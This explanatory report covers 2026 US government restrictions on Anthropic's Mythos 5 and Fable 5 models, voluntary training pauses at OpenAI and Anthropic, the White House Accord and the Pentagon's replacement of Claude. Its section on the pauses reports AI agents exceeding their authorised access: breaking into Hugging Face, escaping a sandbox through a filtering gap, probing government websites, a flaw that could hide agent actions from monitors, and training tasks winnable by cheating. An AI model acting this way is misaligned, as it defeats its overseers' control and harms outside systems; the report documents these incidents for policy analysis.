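Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The order directed agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The framework in Trump's order is voluntary. Under Section 3(c) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that part of the order cannot be read as authority to require a licence or approval before a developer releases a model, so it gave Lutnick no power to block Fable 5. But the order left intact the powers that agencies already had under other laws, including export controls.

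According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model's distribution if its developer ignores the framework. A developer would therefore have good reason to treat the framework as compulsory.

The executive order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, easier to get for agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter worked against that aim by leading Anthropic to cut off everyone's access to one of the strongest models for cybersecurity work.

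### What state users lost and kept

NSA employees must be American citizens, so the order itself did not bar them from Mythos 5. They apparently lost access because Anthropic turned the model off for everyone. Defense One reported that some analysts received notice that they would lose access, and that the change could disrupt at least some of the agency's work.

One of Defense One's anonymous sources suggested that the NSA may have kept earlier versions, which is plausible because Lutnick's order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two private participants, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, told Bloomberg they still had Mythos Preview, although it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep it. An agency in the same position would still have had a model about two months older,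 which would delay its work much less than having no such model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also appears to have lost access. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Chatham House says the order restricted non-American safety institutes, but does not say what AISI lost or whether it kept Mythos Preview. British intelligence had access to Mythos Preview through AISI, so it could also have been affected if AISI lost all access.

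How much the NSA lost depends partly on how useful Mythos had been, and a widely repeated claim exaggerated its usefulness. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." The Economist cited the remark on 14 June, and about a week later people on social media were claiming that Mythos had hacked the NSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*.

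A US official then told the magazine's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was part of an authorised red-team exercise on the agency's own networks. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* reports that an official also told the Associated Press that Mythos had merely found vulnerabilities within hours. Finding a flaw is different from breaking in, but a tool that finds flaws in hours is still valuable to an agency that wants to repair them before an attack.

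### What happened to Anthropic's development

Lutnick's order required a licence for access to the models, but it did not require Anthropic to delete weights or stop training. It could still have slowed the company's research, because it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from both models for two weeks.

The delay seems to have been modest. Anthropic trained an improved safeguard for Fable 5 during the shutdown. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and has since released Mythos 5.2, which it still limits to vetted organisations. Chatham House argues more generally that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. By that stage, the developer has already done most of the training.

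### The order of return

Selected companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 back. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited by Engadget. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

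| Group | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected US companies and agencies | Approved on 26 June | 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Approved on 26 June | Controls lifted on 30 June |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Anthropic was still arranging access with the government on 30 June | 1 July |
| General public | Never had access | 1 July |

Engadget does not name the agencies on the list, so it is uncertain whether the NSA's red teams were among the first to return.

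### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says it stops the method in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic made four broader commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with testing before release.
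- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell officials about them and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will create teams for joint research with the government and supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary industry standard for security and testing.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low for added ability because weaker models could do the same things.

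These commitments are likely to help government AI work because they let the government examine future models sooner, with computing power and expert staff from Anthropic. Anthropic had its own reasons to agree. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

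### Security grounds and the charge of arbitrariness

The case for acting quickly depends on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. If officials had good evidence that those safeguards were failing, months of public rule-making would have given attackers time to use the model.

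The government also seems to have asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove, citing Politico, reports that he resisted the requests. The administration said the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

Critics objected mainly to how the government acted. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would have requested more testing or safeguards before the release, according to Japan Today. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, argued against making such decisions impulsively or through political favouritism. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter urging the government to lift the order. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat in Congress, complained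 that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

Some Trump supporters who had opposed AI regulation defended the order, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Critics including Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, accused them of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely criticised regulation under President Biden.

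Lutnick's order is easier to call arbitrary than the concern behind it. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a British security tester. It also left other models on the market that, according to Anthropic's evidence, could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable do. Kessler told Congress that the government assesses frontier models itself and pointed to CAISI, but S&P Global's account of the hearing doesn't include any findings. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

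The government may have secret evidence, perhaps about the group linked to China, that would make its decision look more reasonable. Without that evidence, one improved classifier seems too small a change to explain why the government considered the model too dangerous for any foreign national on 12 June but safe for the whole world by 1 July.

It is harder to tell whether officials were also punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting its supply-chain-risk designation in court. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they pressured at least one of its rivals in the same month by asking OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

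### The reaction in Europe

The EU gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and lost it within days. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the episode underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). The Commission had presented measures that month to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Asian technology.

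European officials may not have started using the model. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received an invitation to join Glasswing and then learned that it would not get access. If that is right, ENISA lost a tool it planned to use, which would have disrupted its work less than losing one it already relied on.

In Britain's House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not directly address the security concern but stressed that Britain needed its own AI capabilities. Building them would take far longer than the shutdown lasted. Chatham House notes that some countries prefer China's open models, which the US government cannot switch off.

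Allied testers still could not count on access after the controls ended. In September Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic had not left AISI out of such tests before, and it had not explained the decision when ITPro published. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American developers. The Cabinet Office said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

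## Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and Washington's response

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work after their AI agents reached computer systems they should not have. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. No government ordered these halts. The companies stopped training, testing or part of a release, but kept ChatGPT and Claude open to the public.

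| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its unreleased Astra model showed dangerous hacking ability | Some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Other research and customer products | The large run on 28 August. Some small runs were still on hold on 1 September. |
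| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Claude models reached real systems during security tests | Riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks, and some security tests | Other training and the public service | The tests and most of the training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, announced 1 September | GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk | General access to its advanced cyber functions | The release of the rest of the model | OpenAI planned to widen access in stages |
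| OpenAI, announced 25 September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The public service | Training and internal use on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Models already on sale | The report described the release as shelved |

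### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

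The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards it for doing well.

Astra gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets the safeguards for each level of risk. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

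A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company continued other research and customer-facing product work during the two-week pause. OpenAI then resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls, but held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

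OpenAI's two-week pause has ended, but the company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that this takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output, so work that occupied 100 chips would now need about 120. Over a year, this could reduce OpenAI's research more than the pause did.

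### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had let the models run without cyber safeguards for a security evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI, the British testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests.

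Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules used to train a model. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review, and others pending an updated classifier that the company expected to deploy soon.

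Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause. The pause covered models that customers did not yet have, and Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 the day after the announcement.

An earlier slowdown at Anthropic affected its products more. By the spring, its staff were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could win by cheating. In a separate security effort that also began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers kept the features they already had. Both efforts began months before the July incidents became public, so they are not evidence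 of how Anthropic responded to those incidents.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was training on a task that required it to find information about a person in an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to reach other search engines directly. It eventually found a gap in the domain name filtering, got onto the public internet and used a public chatbot.

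OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model. The company announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents on federal government websites. Its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching those sites over the summer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

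OpenAI's wording was broad enough to include customers' use of these models. But Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that when the pause ended, the company said it was resuming training and *internal* use. That suggests it had never cut off customers.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The company now bars internet access during frontier training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which matches the time between the model's escape on 20 September and the restart. If the wider pause began on 25 September, it lasted about six days. OpenAI did not plan to resume training the model that had escaped.

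During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services. These let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company says it found no easy route that agents could have used while evading its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, reported on 22 October that they had also found several vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

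The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is less well documented than the training pauses. Reuters reported it on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal.

### Why these halts differ from closing a chatbot

Italy's 2023 order took away an existing chatbot but left OpenAI free to train the next model. The 2026 pauses did roughly the opposite. Users of ChatGPT or Claude might have noticed only a later release or more frequent refusals.

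OpenAI did temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, that September, but it did so because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Existing subscribers kept their access. The shortage shows how useful the chips that run a public chatbot would be to a developer that closed the chatbot but kept training.

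A training pause would also take longer than a closure to affect government users. At first it would affect nobody, but a long enough pause would delay the next model for every customer, including a laboratory that runs an older copy on its own computer.

### Who received Astra's cyber functions

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the browser test, opening a web page was enough to let Astra run commands on the underlying computer.

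OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A "small group of alpha testers" would get the advanced cyber functions first. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

OpenAI did not name the testers in that announcement, so the announcement does not show whether they included any government body. In August OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra's capabilities, and Britain's Cabinet Office later said that AISI had tested the model. But testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from using it to defend or attack a network. OpenAI's account does not show whether the NSA, for example, received Astra for operations, as it had received Mythos Preview.

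### Effects on defence and intelligence work

Neither company mentioned defence or intelligence customers when it described its pauses, so any estimate of how the pauses affected those customers has to start with the work that stopped.

The pauses probably had little direct effect on agencies, because agencies use models that developers have already trained and the pauses mostly concerned models still in development. The Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its portal the same month OpenAI announced its first pause.

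Agencies waiting for Astra or its successors may have lost some weeks. An agency that planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra could have lost more, unless OpenAI supplied the model separately. Delays of this length are hard to distinguish from those caused by security approval, which can take months.

The Pentagon's move away from Claude followed the contract dispute and was well under way before these pauses began, so they did not cause it.

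### The White House Accord

The administration was already discussing rules with developers when the pauses began. On 4 August the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

President Trump did not want a general slowdown. On 26 September, the day after OpenAI announced its second pause, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. An executive order issued that day told federal agencies to use the term where the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days.

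The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
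3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

These layers respond fairly directly to the summer's incidents, but none requires a company to pause. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so a company has considerable freedom to choose who checks its work and how.

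### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, according to Hindustan Times. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. Michael and Hegseth, who had demanded fewer limits on Claude, now help shape policy on AI risk.

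The force's reported charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. One of its proposals is to examine whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. The force must also report on civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It has 120 days to do so, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October.

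Clayton seems to favour firmer rules on reporting than the Accord contains. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said on 17 October that developers are responsible when their products hack into websites, and that the force was considering mandatory incident reports. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. But he also said the government should stay informed while "not holding people back from making these developments".

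After the force's first meeting, Clayton said the United States needed to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable. The force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Sacks's council of science advisers is to study the risks. Among Democrats in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

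The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss. It is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would work with Clayton, and that American innovators would continue to power development. The task force therefore targets people who steal or misuse AI rather than the pace at which American companies build it.

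### Were the pauses real restraint?

Supporters of a slowdown can point out that two close competitors stopped valuable work without being ordered to. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The companies also showed that a halt can be selective, since they identified the riskiest training, stopped it and restarted it in stages. According to Siddiqui, Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting in September.

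Sceptics reply that the pauses were short, partial and reversible. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI's September incident came less than a month after it had restarted its large run with stronger controls, so the first pause had not fixed everything.

The short duration of the pauses is a weak criticism of them as security measures, because OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to repair particular faults and there would be little point in keeping a training run paused after a successful repair. It is a much stronger argument against treating the pauses as proof that developers would accept a lasting slowdown.

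In August, Anthropic similarly distinguished one company's decision to put safety before speed from an industry-wide slowdown, which it said would require verifiable coordination between governments and companies. Its chief executive's essay and a letter signed by many of its employees called for such coordination. Neither company paused long enough in 2026 to show whether it would hold back while a competitor took its customers, or while the Pentagon was asking for a newer model.

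## What government AI work takes from chatbot companies

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026 over the limits in its contract, Claude was the only AI model on the department's classified systems. The Pentagon took a little over seven months to remove it, and replaced it with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI rather than from its own laboratories. The switch is the best available measure of how much a government AI programme depends on the companies that run public chatbots, because officials had a deadline and a strong political reason to meet it.

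### Replacing Claude during a war

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove the products from their systems, including systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists".

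Claude was hardest to replace in the Maven Smart System, the platform on which the military organises its intelligence, run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other language models helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of a BBC investigation. Some of Maven's prompts and workflows (chains of automated steps) were made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to switch models, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

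In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

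Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account of those months. They said the military had used Claude, which they described as part of Maven, until about the end of September for intelligence gathering and for operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. These sources are anonymous, but Michael had an obvious interest in describing a smooth transition. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions away from Claude while some analysts kept their older workflows.

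In reply to questions from the BBC, the Pentagon said on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. Davies's exemptions might explain the delay, but the department has not said so.

"Ceased" may not cover everything either. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities" and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a write-up of the interview by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. His answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in software. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly had about six Anthropic engineers on site before it lost Mythos 5 in June. Small Wars Journal (2026) takes that number from a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources.

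### What the switch cost

Officials and contractors have mostly described delays and lost work from replacing Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. One official said staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Military Times reported that developers would lose the agents they had built on Claude to sort through data, and that some people delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

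The Pentagon finished faster than Saunders estimated. It may have shortened the certification process, or his estimate may apply only to the most complicated systems. Quality is also hard to judge from outside. In March a contractor called Claude "the best" and said xAI's model Grok gave inconsistent answers. In September Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Rival models had improved in the meantime, so both men could have been right at the time.

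A sudden halt would probably set government work back by more than seven months, because the Pentagon had two advantages when it replaced Anthropic's model. The old model kept running during the replacement, since Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had delivered, and three other developers had models good enough to use. Closing only the public apps would leave both advantages in place, but an order that withdrew every leading American model at once, from agencies as well as the public, would remove them.

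Michael told reporters that depending on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading developer changes so often. A department with several suppliers can lose one with less disruption, but it still depends on the same small industry.

### GenAI.mil and its limits

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, to a workforce of about three million service members, civilians and contractors in December 2025. It launched with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026. All three come from companies that also sell a public chatbot.

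The portal gives staff less than those companies' ordinary customers get. One official told Vincent that Claude, which the official pays for privately and uses at home, does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no API, cannot work inside an email inbox and does not let the official build agents. The last limit may not apply to everyone, since Pentagon trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Another official was happier, and refuses to look at work the team has not put through AI at least once.

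The twelvefold difference is one person's impression and may reflect different tasks. But if other officials use private subscriptions at home for some of their thinking or drafting, closing the public app would take away help that GenAI.mil could not fully replace. Nobody knows how common this is, and the rules on handling government information should keep it rare.

### What the government runs itself

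A government with its own models and computers would need these companies much less. The largest American attempt to build them is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform where researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to plan experiments. The following month the department announced more than $320 million for early work and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The government's main in-house programme therefore also relies on the chatbot companies.

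The laboratories own powerful machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost about $600 million and has 44,544 AMD chips. It mainly simulates nuclear weapons, which leaves limited time for training language models. Nvidia, Oracle and the Energy Department plan to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. xAI had about that many Nvidia chips, of an older and slower type, in one Memphis data centre in 2024.

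Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Government spending | Amount | Days for Anthropic to spend as much on computing |
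|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic, at most | $200 million | 4 |
| Early Genesis Mission funding | $320 million | 6 or 7 |
| El Capitan | $600 million | 12 |
| The Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 271 |

The last row makes government AI spending look larger than it is, because most of that money is for drones, ships and other vehicles that steer themselves. The Pentagon asked for several times as much for 2027, again largely for weapons. The El Capitan figure also makes government spending look larger by comparison, since the laboratory will use the machine for years, while Anthropic's bill recurs daily.

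Models that public institutions train from scratch are correspondingly small. The size of the weapons laboratories' Chandler is not public, but a Swiss project gives an idea of the scale. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text. A common rule of thumb gives the computation that training needs:

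computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Apertus took about 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used about six times as much computation as Apertus did, more than a year earlier, and its model has long since fallen behind the frontier.

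The US government could afford to build a rival to the commercial models. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on computing, less than 2% of an American defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. But building a rival model would take time. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and a government would also have to hire researchers whom the companies pay extremely well. If commercial development stopped, agencies would therefore have to rely on their existing models for at least a year or two.

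### Who pays for the next model

A halt would end companies' income from chatbot subscribers but free the chips that served them. How much each change would affect research on the next model differs greatly between OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue and would bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. That put the consumer share at just under 60%, down from the roughly 70% the Financial Times reported in October 2025.

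Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. In the first half of 2026 it earned $13.06 billion from customers who pay by use and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* ("After reading the prospectus, I finally understand why Anthropic doesn't care about users") on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Subscriptions were about 20% of revenue. Some of those subscriptions are company plans, so individuals must account for less. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic expects payment by use to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue.

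| | OpenAI | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from consumers | Just under 60% (March 2026) | Less than 20% |
| Computing for paying customers | About 30% for all users (2024) | At most 27% |
| Computing for free users | Included above | At most 7% |
| Computing for research, training and internal use | About 70% (2024) | At least 66% |

The Anthropic computing figures are Tom's Hardware's estimates from the accounts, since the company does not publish the split. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $2 billion on serving users. ChatGPT has grown enormously since then, so these figures are dated. But at both companies, research took roughly twice as much computing as serving users, so shutting down their services completely would free fewer chips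 than many people might expect.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research and 40 to run a public chatbot. Its home government then halts the chatbot within the country, where half the users live, so 20 units fall idle. The developer moves all 20 to research.

| | Serving the public | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 40 | 60 | 100 |
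| Soon after the halt | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| After lost revenue cuts the total to 70 | 14 | 56 | 70 |

At first research rises by a third, from 60 to 80, because the developer has already rented the chips and can reassign them in days. Later, without the lost users' payments, it cannot renew all its contracts. If its total falls to 70 and it keeps the 80:20 division, research gets 80% of 70, or 56, which is less than the 60 it had before the halt.

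In general, if research had *R* units, the halt frees *f* units and the developer can still afford a fraction *k* of its old total, then:

research after the halt = *k* × (*R* + *f*)

Here *k* is 0.7, *R* is 60 and *f* is 20. Research shrinks whenever *k* is below *R* / (*R* + *f*), which is 60/80, or 0.75. The developer can therefore lose up to a quarter of its computing in the halt before its research shrinks.

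The contracts determine how soon the loss arrives. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion up to 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion up to 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Leaving those chips idle would gain it nothing, so a halt could shift them to research for years. But either side can end its deal with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, that deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals. A fall from 100 units to 70 could therefore happen within months of a decision to cut.

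### What decides the long-run effect

The example assumes that nobody replaces the lost revenue and that every idle chip goes to research. Changing either assumption can change the result.

| What happens after the halt | Total | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Investors or savings cover the whole loss | 100 | 80 |
| They cover enough to keep 75 units | 75 | 60 |
| Nobody covers it, and the developer cuts evenly | 70 | 56 |
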